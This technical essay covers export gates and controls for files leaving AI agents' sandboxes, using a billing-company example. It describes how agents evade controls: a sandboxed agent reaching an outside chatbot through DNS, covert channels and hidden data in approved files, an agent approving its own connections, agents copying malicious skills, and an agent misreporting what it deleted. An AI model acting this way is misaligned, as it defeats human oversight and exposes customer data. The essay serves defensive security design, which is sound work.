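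If a reviewer blocks the billing patch for the wrong reason, the agent may fix a harmless detail and resubmit the patch with the real flaw still in it. The gate should therefore require the reviewer to name the flaw and cite the code that proves it, and should let the reviewer read the whole repository. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can replace human inspection, but acknowledges that an AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code. It recommends using several independent reviewers that must agree.

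The UK government has tried a mixed approach on its own public code. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, from the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, reports 407 findings across nine organisations in a month, for £13,000 in model fees, or about £32 each. One team ran ordinary scanners first and had models investigate the results. Another used a chain of agents that challenged one another, and a person then checked every line. The centre gives no false-alarm rate, but it says that agents produced possible findings far faster than people could validate them, so much of the cost is staff time that the £32 doesn't include.

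### The xz backdoor

The best-known recent malicious code to get past a project's reviewers was in xz, a compression tool that most Linux systems include. A contributor using the name Jia Tan sent a first patch in October 2021. In 2022, other personas began pressing the maintainer, Lasse Collin, to give Tan a larger role, according to CyberScoop. Tan did useful work for more than two years, as Russ Cox recounts in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). Tan eventually became co-maintainer and could add code without anyone's approval, The Intercept (2024) reported.

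Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) dates the two backdoored releases to late February and 9 March 2024. Most of the payload was in compressed files that looked like test data, which people expect to be unreadable in a compression project. Anyone reading the repository would have seen these files, but not the script that activated the payload during the build. That script was only in the release archives, the packaged source code that Linux distributors download.

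The backdoor targeted SSH, the standard program for logging in to a server remotely. SSH does not use xz directly, but several Linux distributions had modified it in a way that loaded xz's library. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, describes finding the backdoor after logins on his test system used too much processor time and a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. A memory-checking tool had also reported errors. Few stable systems had adopted the releases when he found it. Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, attributes the discovery to Freund's diligence and perhaps luck.

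A build is reproducible if anyone who repeats it from the same source gets the same program, bit for bit. Reproducibility alone would not have exposed the xz backdoor, because two people building from the same poisoned archive would have produced the same backdoor. *How NixOS could have detected the XZ supply-chain attack* (2025) proposes building a second copy from independently obtained source and comparing the two. The script that activated the backdoor was missing from the repository, so a copy built from the repository should have differed.

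That comparison could also have missed the backdoor. The script acted only during certain Linux package builds, so building both copies under other conditions could have produced two clean, matching programs. If Tan had put the script in the repository as well, both copies would have contained the backdoor. Reproducible builds can show that a program came from a given source, but people still have to judge whether that source is safe.

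The billing company already builds from reviewed source, which removes the risk from the release archive. It should treat test data with the same suspicion. For example, the agent can supply a short script that generates the two sample workbooks, so that a reviewer can read how they were made. The company should also compare the running times of the old and new versions, because an unexplained slowdown exposed the xz backdoor.

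### Skills that agents write and share

A skill is a reusable package of instructions, often with scripts, that tells an agent how to do a particular kind of task. It can carry a payload in its code, its instructions or a combination of the two. Agents download skills from public registries, and some write their own and save them for later jobs. If the billing agent saves a skill for handling refunds, that skill is an artifact, and every agent that later loads it is a consumer.

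Estimates of how many public skills are malicious vary widely. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 among 98,380, or 0.16%. *MalSkills* (2026) flagged 620 of 150,108, and reviewers confirmed 400 of those. According to *SKILLLITE* (2026), Cisco reported in March 2026 that a single campaign had planted more than 800 malicious skills in the ClawHub registry, about a fifth of its contents. The average rate across registries is therefore a poor guide to the risk in any one of them.

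Scanners do not reliably separate malicious code from harmless code. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. The most sensitive configuration, from Sentry, caught 98.4% of the malicious skills but flagged 23% of the harmless ones. VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus engines, flagged only four harmless skills but caught just 21.6% of the malicious ones. Its detection rate was 66 percentage points higher on malicious skills from real registries than on the others, but two accounts had uploaded 81% of those registry samples. A skill that an agent has just written will not resemble those uploads, so the lower rate is the safer guide for checking exported code.

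An agent can also copy a payload into a skill of its own. In *EVOMAL*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) put eight malicious skills into a library with 232 harmless ones and gave six models 153 programming tasks. Depending on the model, the agent wrote and saved a new malicious skill in 20.3–41.8% of the tasks. The planted skills contained wording that encouraged copying, but one model copied the payload in 11.1% of tasks even without that wording. In a longer test, three of the six models kept producing malicious skills after the researchers removed the planted ones, because the agents' own copies were still in the library.

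A code scanner caught all eight planted skills at first, but only a quarter of them after a small change to the payload. A short instruction telling the agent to distrust the wording worked much better, keeping the attack's success rate at or below 6.7% in every test. The instruction adds little enough overhead to use everywhere, but it depends on the model following it. EVOMAL's stricter remedy is to quarantine skills written by agents so that no agent can load them until a curator has reviewed and signed them.

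In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested how tampered files affect OpenClaw, a personal agent, using four models and live connections to email and payment services. Harmful requests succeeded 24.6% of the time on average with clean files, and 64–74% of the time after the researchers tampered with the agent's skills, identity files or memory. On the most vulnerable model, 63.8% of attacks that used skills still succeeded against the best defence, because a skill's scripts can run without the model reading them.

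Wang and colleagues also told the agents to wait for the owner's approval before changing their memory or identity files. Malicious changes fell from 87% to 5%, but the agents also rejected nearly all the legitimate ones. An export gate can hold all such files outside the agent's reach, as it does with other artifacts, and let a reviewer approve the useful ones, so the agent doesn't have to tell malicious changes from legitimate ones.

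### Package names that do not exist

Models sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist, and an attacker can register such a name and wait for someone to install the package. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) examined 199,840 answers that five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 gave to programming questions. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names they mentioned, about the same share as the best commercial models of 2024. All five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registered one of these could reach users of several AI companies.

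Of 2,282 package names that the models invented, only 25 gained a real package within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names previously used for malware that the registries have since removed. Agents that can look up packages may invent fewer names than these models did from memory.

Looking up package names at the gate catches names that nobody has registered, but misses those that an attacker has recently registered. The developer who reviews a new dependency should also check its age, publisher and history. For a routine job, the company can allow only packages it already uses, which blocks both unregistered names and those newly registered by attackers, though it will occasionally lead to a request for an exception.

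### Asking for code that is easier to check

The company can make all these checks easier by asking the agent for less, such as a single function instead of a patch that may change anything. The function would take the old plan, the new plan, the day of the change and the length of the month, and return the month's charge. The company's own code would call it in an environment without files, network or clock, and with nothing saved between calls.

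With an interface this narrow, the company may be able to test every possible input. If it sells six plans, a customer can switch in 30 ways. Months of 28, 29, 30 and 31 days give 118 combinations of day and month length, so there are 30 × 118 = 3,540 cases. A program can confirm in seconds that the charge is never above the more expensive plan's price or below the cheaper plan's. But even a perfect pricing function will not help if the fault is elsewhere, for example if customers pay twice because the billing run sometimes starts twice.

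Restricted languages apply the same idea to larger programs. Every program in a language without unlimited loops finishes, which settles the question behind Turing's proof. Linux takes a similar approach to small programs that users load into its kernel through eBPF. A verifier must first establish that the program will finish and use only permitted memory. It treats "don't know" as a refusal, so it rejects some harmless programs that it cannot analyze.

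When there are too many cases to test, the agent can supply a machine-checked proof, a chain of logical steps that a small program can verify. George Necula and Peter Lee developed this idea in the 1990s as proof-carrying code. The producer does the hard work of finding the proof, and the recipient only has to check it. The company doesn't have to trust the agent, as long as the gate runs its own checker on the exact code it will release and the company has written the property to be proved.

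A proof about code covers only the property proved. If the agent proves that its code never refunds customers more than they paid, the code could still refund nothing to anyone. The company could also require proof that every customer ends up paying the correct price, but it would have to define the correct price, and if that definition is wrong, code that meets it can still charge the wrong amount. Code that satisfies both properties could also write customers' addresses to a log.

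Proofs also rest on assumptions. EVOMAL includes a theorem that its quarantine stops malicious skills from spreading through the agents' own copies. The theorem assumes that nobody can forge the curator's signature and that the curator controls what enters the library. It does not guarantee that the curator will recognise a malicious skill, and the first one signed can still do harm.

In the billing patch, a proof is most worthwhile for the function that calculates money, because the company can state the rule precisely and a mistake affects every customer. The developer still needs to review the rest of the code in the four billing source files, and the test server still needs to run without secrets.

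## Keeping secrets from leaving inside permitted files

Code that passes every test can still leak a customer's address from the sandbox. How likely the gate is to catch such a leak depends on how the information got into the file.

Plain disclosure is the easiest kind of leak to find. While debugging the billing program, the agent might log a request that includes an access key, or copy a real customer's row into a test file. The key or row isn't disguised, so it looks the same in the artifact as it did in the sandbox.

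Disclosure by inference happens when a reader can work out a fact that the file doesn't contain. Suppose the agent sends the accountants a report showing that 2,000 refunds total 31,480.00, then a corrected version showing that 1,999 refunds total 31,458.50. Anyone who has both versions and knows which customer was removed can subtract to find that this customer's refund was 21.50. A search for names or account numbers would find nothing in either file. The gate can refuse totals that cover too few customers, as secure research centres do before they release statistics, but it has to compare each file with earlier releases to detect that the difference between two totals reveals one customer's refund.

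Deliberate concealment means the agent, or an outsider directing it, disguises the information so that a check will miss it. Most available tools were built to catch plain disclosure and work much less well against concealment.

### How secret scanners work

A secret scanner searches text for passwords, access keys and other credentials. Many services issue keys with a fixed prefix, length and character set, so the scanner has a pattern for each type. For keys without a recognisable format, it can measure how random a string looks. The usual measure is entropy per character,

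H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where *p* is the share of the string that each distinct character takes up. In "password", the letter s makes up a quarter of the string and six other letters make up an eighth each, so H is 2.75 bits. A long random key written in the 16 hexadecimal digits comes close to 4 bits. A scanner with a threshold of 3.5 would flag the key and ignore "password", even if somebody had used that word as a password. It would also flag many of the harmless file hashes that fill a lockfile.

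Some scanners, such as TruffleHog, can also check whether a suspected credential works by trying it on the service that issued it. This removes many false alarms, but it requires a network connection, which the gate's filters should not have. A separate program can run the test later if a reviewer asks.

### Published accuracy figures

Recall is the share of real secrets that a scanner finds. *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (2025) argues that recall generally matters more than precision, because a missed secret can lead to a serious breach. This is also true at an export gate, until false alarms become so frequent that reviewers start approving files without reading them.

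Mishra (2026), in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, tested whether scanners still detect a credential when the text around it changes. The study generated fake credentials from each detection rule's pattern and put them where real ones occur, such as a settings file or a function call. Mishra's own scanner, which has 43 rules, detected at least 99.76% of them in each of ten contexts but only 52.33% when the credential ended in a hyphen. Five rules incorrectly located the end of such a credential. The scanner's entropy check caught some of the missed credentials but reported them as less severe.

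The low figure is a worst case. Mishra calculates that the fault would affect one in 64 real tokens of one common type and none of another. Every test credential fitted a pattern the scanner already had, so the high figure, 99.76%, doesn't cover keys for which nobody has written a rule.

Gitleaks, another popular scanner, missed six of the nine credential types it could otherwise detect in some contexts, because it recognized a credential only when the next character was on a fixed list. TruffleHog didn't have this weakness but covered the fewest types. Mishra declines to rank the three tools because a scanner tends to find or miss all credentials of a given type, so hundreds of samples gave only ten independent comparisons. None of the differences in recall was statistically significant, and the order of the tools by false alarms reversed on 292,527 lines of real code.

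*Secrets That Survive Everything* (Gorijala, 2026) compares tools on 194 credentials exposed in live web applications. Among the tools that found any, Cariddi, which is mainly a web crawler, had the lowest reported recall at 1.0%, or two credentials. Gorijala wrote one of the tools, but had a language model compile the list of credentials without access to that tool's rules or output. A model from a different company then validated the list. Any secret that the first model overlooked would be missing from the count.

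Published results range from 1.0% to 99.76%, so the choice of test matters at least as much as the choice of tool. The billing company should plant fake credentials in typical artifacts from its own agents and count how many the scanner finds. It should repeat the test after every rule change, because Mishra's first attempted repair looked plausible but stopped two rules from working in a case they had handled before.

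A buyer should also ask what counts as a detection. OpenAI (2026) scores its Privacy Filter, a model that marks secrets in text, both on separate pieces of a secret and on exact matches of the whole. The difference matters if the gate blanks out the marked text instead of rejecting the whole file, because a partly marked password would leave some of its characters in the released file.

### Keywords, labels and fingerprints

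Governments rely heavily on labels. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Data transfers* (2026) requires a check for unsuitable protective markings whenever someone manually exports data from a system. For systems classified SECRET or TOP SECRET, it also requires a keyword search of all the text in the data.

A marking is useful if the document's author applied it honestly. At an export gate, the author is the agent, so the gate should base the label on the job instead. If the sandbox held customer records, every artifact starts out labeled as customer data, and only a check or a reviewer can lower the label. Searching for keywords is still worthwhile because it catches accidents, such as a copied page headed "confidential".

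Exact-match fingerprints detect the company's own data. Before the job starts, the company hashes every protected value, such as each customer's email address and account number, and stores the hashes. The gate then hashes each value in an outgoing file and checks for a match in the stored list. Unlike a pattern for email addresses, this method can distinguish a real customer's address from an invented one in a test file.

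Plain hashes don't adequately protect short values. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million possibilities, so an intruder who stole the list of hashes could hash every possibility and recover the numbers. The company should use a keyed hash, which nobody can compute without a secret key, and keep the key in a small lookup service outside the filter.

Short values also match by accident. If the company has 40,000 customers with eight-digit account numbers, an unrelated eight-digit number has a 0.04% chance of matching one. A file with 10,000 such numbers would produce about four false matches. Requiring two values from the same customer, such as an account number and a surname, removes nearly all of these.

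For longer documents, the company can fingerprint overlapping runs of words. A paragraph of 100 words contains 93 runs of eight words. Changing one word in the middle alters eight of them and leaves 85 that still match, so the method still works after light editing. It fails when a paraphrase leaves no run of eight words intact.

### Why encoding and paraphrase defeat matching

All these checks compare characters, so they can miss information that has been reworded or encoded. An agent can disclose a customer's complaint by summarising it, without copying a sentence. Ordinary software also encodes text for harmless reasons, and an encoded key no longer fits the key's pattern.

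A scanner can decode the common encodings before it searches. Tracekit Box, for example, looks for a known key as written and in four standard encodings. Adding more encodings would help catch accidental leaks, but the list can never be complete, and somebody hiding a key would choose one that isn't on it.

For narrow formats, the gate can avoid the problem by refusing whatever it cannot interpret. A refund row has no field for a paraphrased complaint. A report has to contain free text, so the company can add a language model that checks it for protected facts, however they are worded. The model may catch the summarised complaint, but text in the report might mislead it, and it cannot recognise information that has no visible meaning.

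### Lampson's confinement problem

This problem is older than AI agents. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Butler Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data and wants to be sure that the program cannot pass the data to the program's owner. Even if the customer blocks the program's files and messages, the program could hide information in the bill that its owner is entitled to receive. It could also leak information through something that was never meant for communication, such as how busy it keeps the computer, which Lampson called a covert channel.

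Ghosh recounts OpenAI's September 2026 report that an agent in a training sandbox had reached an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. The sandbox's network filter did not cover DNS. Tracekit Box closes that route by looking up names on the host instead of in the virtual machine.

Hidden data in an approved artifact is closer to Lampson's bill, because the recipient is supposed to receive the file. An author can hide a message in innocent-looking content whenever there are choices that the recipient would not notice or care about. The gate can reduce those choices by re-encoding the file in one fixed form. This may destroy some hidden data but cannot be relied on to remove all of it, because re-encoding must preserve what the recipient needs, and a sender who expects the conversion can plan for it.

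The remedy is strongest when the company can calculate the correct file itself. If its own program recomputes every refund and writes the rows in a fixed order, the agent has no choices left to make in the sheet. The remedy is weakest for the PDF report, because there are countless acceptable ways to write twelve pages about a billing fault.

Designers of secure systems accepted that they could not close every covert channel, so they began estimating how fast each could carry data. The US Defense Department's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book, required these estimates for its higher ratings. It classed channels of less than one bit per second as acceptable in most settings and described rates above 100 bits per second as high. It also called for systems to be able to record the use of channels faster than one bit every ten seconds.

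Those thresholds date from a time of slow terminals and were never a safe limit for keys. A channel of one bit per second would leak a 256-bit key in 4 minutes and 16 seconds, but a terabyte would take about 2,500 years even at 100 bits per second.

### What a volume limit protects

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate for an export gate. If *S* is the size of the secret, *V* is the amount of data the gate passes each day and *h* is the share of it that could be hidden data, the secret takes

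*S* / (*V* × *h*)

days to leave. Suppose the gate passes 100 MB a day and 1% of that could be hidden, which makes 1 MB a day. A model of one terabyte is a million megabytes, so it would take a million days. A 32-byte key needs only 3,200 bytes of cover at the same rate, and almost any artifact is larger than that.

The table adds two cases between these extremes, and shows what happens if a company runs 1,000 gates with the same allowance each.

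| Secret | Size | Through one gate | Through 1,000 gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access key | 32 bytes | In the first file | In the first file |
| List of 2,000 customers | 200 KB | A fifth of a day | Under 20 seconds |
| Customer database | 10 GB | 27 years | 10 days |
| Model | 1 TB | 2,700 years | 2.7 years |

The last column assumes that an attacker can coordinate all the gates and that traffic is even through the day. This column is the reason to set a limit for the whole company as well as for each job. The 1% is also an assumption, and nobody can measure the true share of hidden data in a file as free-form as a report. A cautious designer can assume that every byte is hidden data. Sending the model out through one gate would then take 10,000 days, or 27 years, which is still a useful delay.

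No practical volume limit protects the key. Stretching the leak over a year would require the gate to pass fewer than nine bytes a day. Short-lived keys help, because a credential that expires after an hour is worthless to somebody who receives it the next morning.

People also have time to notice a slow leak. The Australian Signals Directorate requires staff to verify at least part of the transfer logs every month, and says this can help reveal attempts to take data out. Staff would do dozens of these reviews during a theft that lasted years, but a key could be stolen before the first one.

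### Anthropic's bandwidth limits

Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave the environments that hold its weights. Because the weights are so large, a thief must either take a long time or cause unusual traffic that security systems can block. Anthropic hopes eventually to set the limits so low that stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had taken over much of its systems. To set the limits, the company also had to find out how data was leaving its internal systems.

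The controls appear to remain in use. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed them among ten notable protections for "multi-terabyte" weights and said its security programme did not cover attacks by states or sophisticated insiders. A security blogger's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), found the controls still on the list that month. Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten protections without saying which six.

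In October, Anthropic said it planned to run models in isolated environments in the near future, and it has set 1 July 2027 as its target date for hardening its systems more widely. Its descriptions of the bandwidth limits give no rate, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft would take.

The same review describes an incident that limits on transferring weights could not have prevented, because no weights left the company. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained an API key, a credential for using Anthropic's models. The key gave access to several models, including the unreleased Claude Mythos Preview, which was reachable for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

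### Credential brokering

Keeping a secret out of the sandbox protects it better than any search of outgoing files, because the search has to recognise the secret in every possible form. Credential brokering keeps keys out this way. A program outside the sandbox, the broker, holds the real key and adds it to the agent's requests, so the agent can use a service without seeing the key.

In Tracekit Box, the operator ties each key to named hosts and to one header (a labelled field at the start of a web request). The agent receives a meaningless placeholder and uses it in place of the key. When a request goes to a permitted host with the placeholder in the right header, the broker substitutes the real key. If the broker finds the placeholder or the key anywhere else, it blocks the request and records the attempt. It also removes the key from replies, in case the service repeats it.

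Box also searches for secrets, but before the job starts. It rejects any project file, environment setting or command line that contains the real key. This is much easier than searching files on the way out, because the company knows exactly what to look for and the agent has not yet had a chance to disguise the key.

Brokering has limits, some of which Ghosh acknowledges. Box controls which hosts an agent may contact but does not check what the agent sends them, and some hosts will pass data on. For example, the public server that fetches packages for the Go programming language can relay project data elsewhere. On encrypted connections to hosts without a key of their own, Box can normally detect only where the traffic is going. The agent could leak a placeholder over such a connection, but not the key itself.

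An agent can also misuse a key that it cannot steal. If the broker adds a payment key to any request for the payment service, the agent can issue refunds through the broker. The key should therefore carry only the permissions the job needs. For the billing job, it might allow reading invoices but not paying anyone. A service might also return a new access token in a reply, and the broker would not remove it because it has no record of that token. The broker also holds every key in one place, which makes it as attractive a target as the package proxy that OpenAI's agents took over.

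Brokering works for keys mainly because the agent never needs to read them, but it does need to read billing histories. The company can protect these in a similar way by replacing each real account number with a stand-in before the data enters the sandbox and leaving out names, home addresses and card details. The agent returns a refund sheet with stand-in numbers, and after the checks, a program outside the sandbox swaps the real ones back in for finance. A billing history with an unusual pattern might still identify a customer, and the agent would need real addresses or realistic invented ones to investigate a fault that depends on the contents of an address. For most double charges, though, the agent needs only the plans, dates and amounts.

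## Human release decisions and signed records

A program can check that a refund sheet holds only account numbers, amounts and reason codes, but not whether the accountants need to know what a particular customer complained about, because that depends on why the company is sending the report. A person has to decide that. People decide badly when they have too many files to approve, so the gate should refer a file to them only when their judgement would improve the decision.

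### When a person has to approve

The Australian Signals Directorate's rules on data transfers, published on 9 June 2026, require a "trustworthy source" to review, authorise and digitally sign data before it leaves a SECRET or TOP SECRET system. When staff export such data by hand, for example on a removable disk, they must validate the signature and run a keyword search. Imports and exports that fail a check go to quarantine.

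The signature ties the approval to one exact file. If anyone changes the file after the approval, the signature no longer matches and the transfer should stop.

A trustworthy source can be a service as well as a person, provided the chief information security officer has verified and authorised it. An export gate can use the same freedom. A program can approve the agent's closing message, or a reference page that the gate has regenerated itself. A person should decide in these cases:

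- The file contains free text or code that no program can fully check.
- The file is in quarantine, or someone has asked for an exception to a rule.
- The file is going outside the company, or to a recipient not in the inventory.
- The release will trigger something hard to undo, such as 2,000 payments.

### How research environments check results

Under the Australian rules, each organisation chooses its own method of review. Trusted research environments are secure systems in which scientists analyse confidential data, such as health records. Most of them check results before release, and they have published much more about their methods.

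*Understanding output checking* (Green, Ritchie and Smith, 2020), a study for the EU's statistics office, lists Australia, France, Germany and the UK among the countries that check every output. Denmark checked every output from inexperienced researchers and a random selection from the rest, while Sweden and the European Central Bank trusted researchers to check their own work.

OpenSAFELY, a British platform for research on health data, has two people check each file independently. Each checker approves the file, approves it subject to a change, or rejects it. Researchers must remove any count of seven or less and round the others before using them to calculate percentages, according to OpenSAFELY's *Review process for release requests*. The checkers are experienced data scientists who must also take a course and pass an exam (Bennett Institute, *Output checking helps to keep private data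 safe*, 2025).

The workload for human checkers is modest. The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) reports 447 requests in the 16 months to October 2022, with a median of five files each. Checkers answered 91% of requests within a week. They timed 75 requests, of which about 55% took less than 10 minutes and about 95% took less than 30. The few requests that took 30 to 40 minutes accounted for just over 30% of the checkers' time.

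OpenSAFELY also publishes the most common reasons for rejection.

| Problem | Share of rejections |
|---|---|
| Counts not rounded | About 30% |
| Too little context to judge the file | About 25% |
| Small counts not properly removed | About 20% |
| Underlying data missing | About 10% |
| File type not allowed | About 10% |

These figures cover only what the checkers caught, so they don't show how many disclosive results both checkers missed. Somebody could measure that by giving the checkers files with known faults.

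A program could catch several of these problems, and research environments have begun to try this. *Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)*, by Smith, Albashir and colleagues, reports that Grampian Data Safe Haven, a Scottish environment, ran a semi-automated tool on past projects and judged it as accurate as a human checker. The comparison doesn't include error rates, so it doesn't show how accurate either was. The UK's Office for National Statistics has tried a similar tool in its research service, where two people review every output by hand. DARE UK's *SOAR* describes that trial but gives no figures for how well the tool worked.

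### Code and trained models

Scientists also want to take out the programs they write. UoM Data Science Platforms' *Safe Outputs & Disclosure Control*, a skills framework for the staff of such environments, recommends automatically searching the code for passwords, keys and network addresses, and reviewing it for restricted data. Health Data Research UK's principles let people apply to take out code and require an appeals process for release decisions.

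A trained model is harder to check because it can retain details of the people in its training data without storing them in readable form. Smith and colleagues developed tools that attack the model before release. One common test, membership inference, is an attempt to determine whether a particular person's record was in the training data. A staff member describes in a text file how the researcher trained the model, then runs a script that tries the most informative attacks and writes a risk report.

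The team could accurately predict which models based on decision trees were needlessly risky. This risk was only weakly related to how well a model did its task. Checks for more complex models were still future work in 2023. If the billing agent trained a model to predict double charges, the company should treat the model as customer data, even if the file contains no names.

### What the approver should see

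Missing context caused a quarter of OpenSAFELY's rejections, and an export gate can supply most of that context automatically. The approver's screen for the refund sheet should include the following:

| Evidence | Refund sheet |
|---|---|
| The rebuilt artifact | The exact workbook that finance will receive |
| The differences | Columns and rows the gate removed, and changes since any earlier version |
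| The filters' results | Each check with its version, outcome and warnings |
| The destination | The finance folder, and the payment program that will act on the sheet |
| The original request | The company's own instructions for the job |

The agent's explanation can appear too, but the screen should label it as the agent's. OpenSAFELY's checkers quite often find that a researcher has described a method for removing small counts but not applied it properly. An agent could likewise report that it had deleted the addresses when it had deleted only one of two address columns.

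The screen should also show recent releases based on the same data, to help catch disclosure by inference. Nobody can check every combination of releases. Comparing a new report with each of 1,000 earlier ones takes 1,000 comparisons, but comparing it with every pair of them takes 499,500. Statistics offices therefore limit the search, for example to the same researcher's recent outputs, as Green and colleagues note.

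### Who may not approve

Neither the agent nor another agent working on the same job may approve the file. The person who set the task should not be the only approver, because they want the result and may have passed on malicious instructions without noticing. Research environments differ on this point. OpenSAFELY uses independent checkers, whereas under the instructions from ICODA (2021), an alliance for sharing COVID-19 data, project leads or workspace administrators do the review.

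ICODA also makes reviewers responsible for releasing only results they understand and are confident will not disclose anything. An export gate should have the same rule. It would stop a security analyst from approving refund totals alone, and a finance clerk from approving the patch.

The approver's account needs protection as well. Ghosh warns that an agent managing Tracekit Box from outside could approve its own network connections if it could run commands under the same user account as Box. The same problem arises when a developer approves releases on a laptop where a coding agent runs under the developer's account. Approval should require a separate login, preferably with a physical key that the developer has to touch.

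### Approval fatigue

Claude Code originally asked users for approval before every file change, command or network connection. Within weeks, Anthropic noticed approval fatigue, with users paying less attention to each request as they saw more of them. Users approved about 93% of requests, but this doesn't show whether they were reading them. Most requests were probably harmless, so careful users and users who had stopped reading would approve about as many. Users who tire of the prompts can also switch them all off, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as unsafe in most situations.

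Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching for problems. Watching for problems doesn't work for an export gate, because interrupting an agent does not bring back a file it has already sent.

All these figures come from one company and concern permission prompts, not finished files. The research environments suggest that people can do better under different conditions. OpenSAFELY's checkers received about 28 requests a month in total, and they were trained and assigned to check them. A Claude Code user has to answer requests while working on something else. But there is no miss rate for the checkers, so nobody can tell how much better they do.

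### Comparing the remedies

The simplest remedy is to ask for fewer, larger decisions. When Anthropic put Claude Code in a sandbox where it could work largely without asking for permission, the number of prompts fell by 84%. An export gate can likewise require one decision when the job is finished instead of one for each draft. However, reviewers may miss a bad file in a large bundle. OpenSAFELY compromises by accepting one request for several files but having checkers grade each file separately.

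A program can also decide the routine cases. Alves and Ritchie, in *Runners, repeaters, strangers and aliens*, sort requests by how much judgement they need. They estimate from personal experience that 80–90% are for routine results, the "runners". Checkers with more training handle results that depend on context, and specialists handle new kinds of result and decide how to treat them in future. The "aliens" are requests the service was never meant to handle, such as one for a whole dataset.

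Full automation is possible if the rules are strict enough. Norway's microdata.no automates every release decision, with an initial minimum of 1,000 observations for tables. LISSY, a service for income and wealth data, handled 73,000 jobs in 2018 by applying strict automatic rules and sending some cases to a person.

Alves and Ritchie prefer strict rules with exceptions. A researcher may request an exception if the result is safe, the detail matters and such requests are rare. Researchers have a reason to make few requests because exceptions take longer to clear. An agent can write a persuasive request for every file, so the gate should accept requests only from the person responsible for the job, and should count them.

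Claude Code's auto mode uses a model to approve the safer actions, though it checks commands rather than files. It blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands but misses about 17% of overeager actions, and Anthropic describes it as one layer of defence inside a sandbox. A similar miss rate would be far too high for a gate that had no other check on customer data.

Sampling saves more of the reviewers' time but protects less. According to its *Transferring of analysis results*, Statistics Denmark checks every file that it cannot verify and a sample of the other types. It can sanction researchers who break the rules, so even a small chance of discovery gives them a reason to be careful, but the company has no comparable way to deter an agent.

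If reviewers read a random share *s* of the files, their chance of seeing at least one of *k* bad ones is 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ. With a 10% sample, a single bad file has a 90% chance of going out unread, and it takes 22 bad files to give reviewers a 90% chance of seeing one. In *Setting up output checking processes*, a guide for data services, Green, Kendal and colleagues (2024) accept random checks where resources are very short but note that nobody knows how effective they are. At an export gate, sampling is useful for finding repeated mistakes among automatic approvals, but it should not replace the review of a file that could do serious harm on its own.

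A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers are likely to make different mistakes. If both read the same misleading summary, they may both believe it, just as two filters that share a library miss the same files. The 2024 guide recommends that the second reviewer check after the first. OpenSAFELY's independent reviews seem better for risky files, because a second reviewer who can see the first one's approval may look less carefully.

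Having two reviewers check each file also doubles the staff time. If a gate quarantines 40 harmless files a day and each review takes 10 minutes, the reviews would take 6 hours 40 minutes a day with one reviewer per file and 13 hours 20 minutes with two. The billing company should therefore require a second reviewer for only a few types of file.

| Artifact | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Closing message | A program |
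| Patch and test files | One developer who did not set the task, in a single review; a second for code that calculates money |
| Report for managers | One person who knows the billing system |
| Report for the accountants | The same person, and someone responsible for customer data |
| Refund sheet | Two people in finance, neither of whom set the task |

### What a signed record contains

The company may need to prove later which file releases people approved. With a digital signature, the holder of a private key signs a record, and anyone with the matching public key can check that nobody has changed the record since.

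The gate should sign a record containing the hashes of the agent's original file and the rebuilt one, the filters' versions and results, the destination, and the approver's name and decision. If the signature didn't cover the destination, somebody could reuse the approval for sending the refund sheet to finance to send the same sheet to the accountants.

The agent must not be able to reach the private key, because it could use the key to sign an approval that nobody gave. In Tracekit Box, the signing program that decides on each file also holds the key. A chain of hashes links the records, so removing one from the middle breaks the chain. If the signing program stops responding, Box blocks all further actions. If Box can't save a required record, it stops the job and notes the gap.

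A record could leak secrets if it copied everything it described. For many entries, Box's exported record contains only the size and a keyed hash of the content.

How much a record proves depends on who else could have used the key. Ghosh describes four arrangements.

| Where the signing program runs | Who could forge a record |
|---|---|
| Under the same user account as Box | Any program running under that account, but not the agent in its virtual machine |
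| Under its own account on the same machine | The machine's administrator, or anyone who controls that account |
| Under its own account, with a witness on another machine | The same people, but the witness would expose changes to records it had already countersigned |
| Inside a GitHub workflow | The workflow job itself |

All the records in Ghosh's paper come from the weakest level, which covers the first and last rows. The demonstration run's 102 signed records pass verification, which shows that nobody altered them after signing, but not whose machine produced them. The billing company should run the signing program under its own account on the gate's machine and use a witness elsewhere, because an investigator may need to rule out the gate's administrator.

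### SLSA and in-toto

A company can use in-toto, an open standard for signed statements about software, instead of inventing its own record format. Each statement identifies one or more files by hash and attaches a claim of a stated type, for example that a set of tests passed. An in-toto layout lists the steps a file must go through and whose key must sign each one. A verifier can then confirm that the output of one step was the input of the next, which the company needs to prove for the series of filters in its export gate.

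SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines a type of claim called provenance, which records which system built a program, from what source and with what settings. SLSA also grades the build system. Build level 1 requires provenance to exist. At level 2, a hosted build service must generate and sign it. At level 3, the service must also isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key away from the build steps, for the same reason that Box keeps its key away from the agent.

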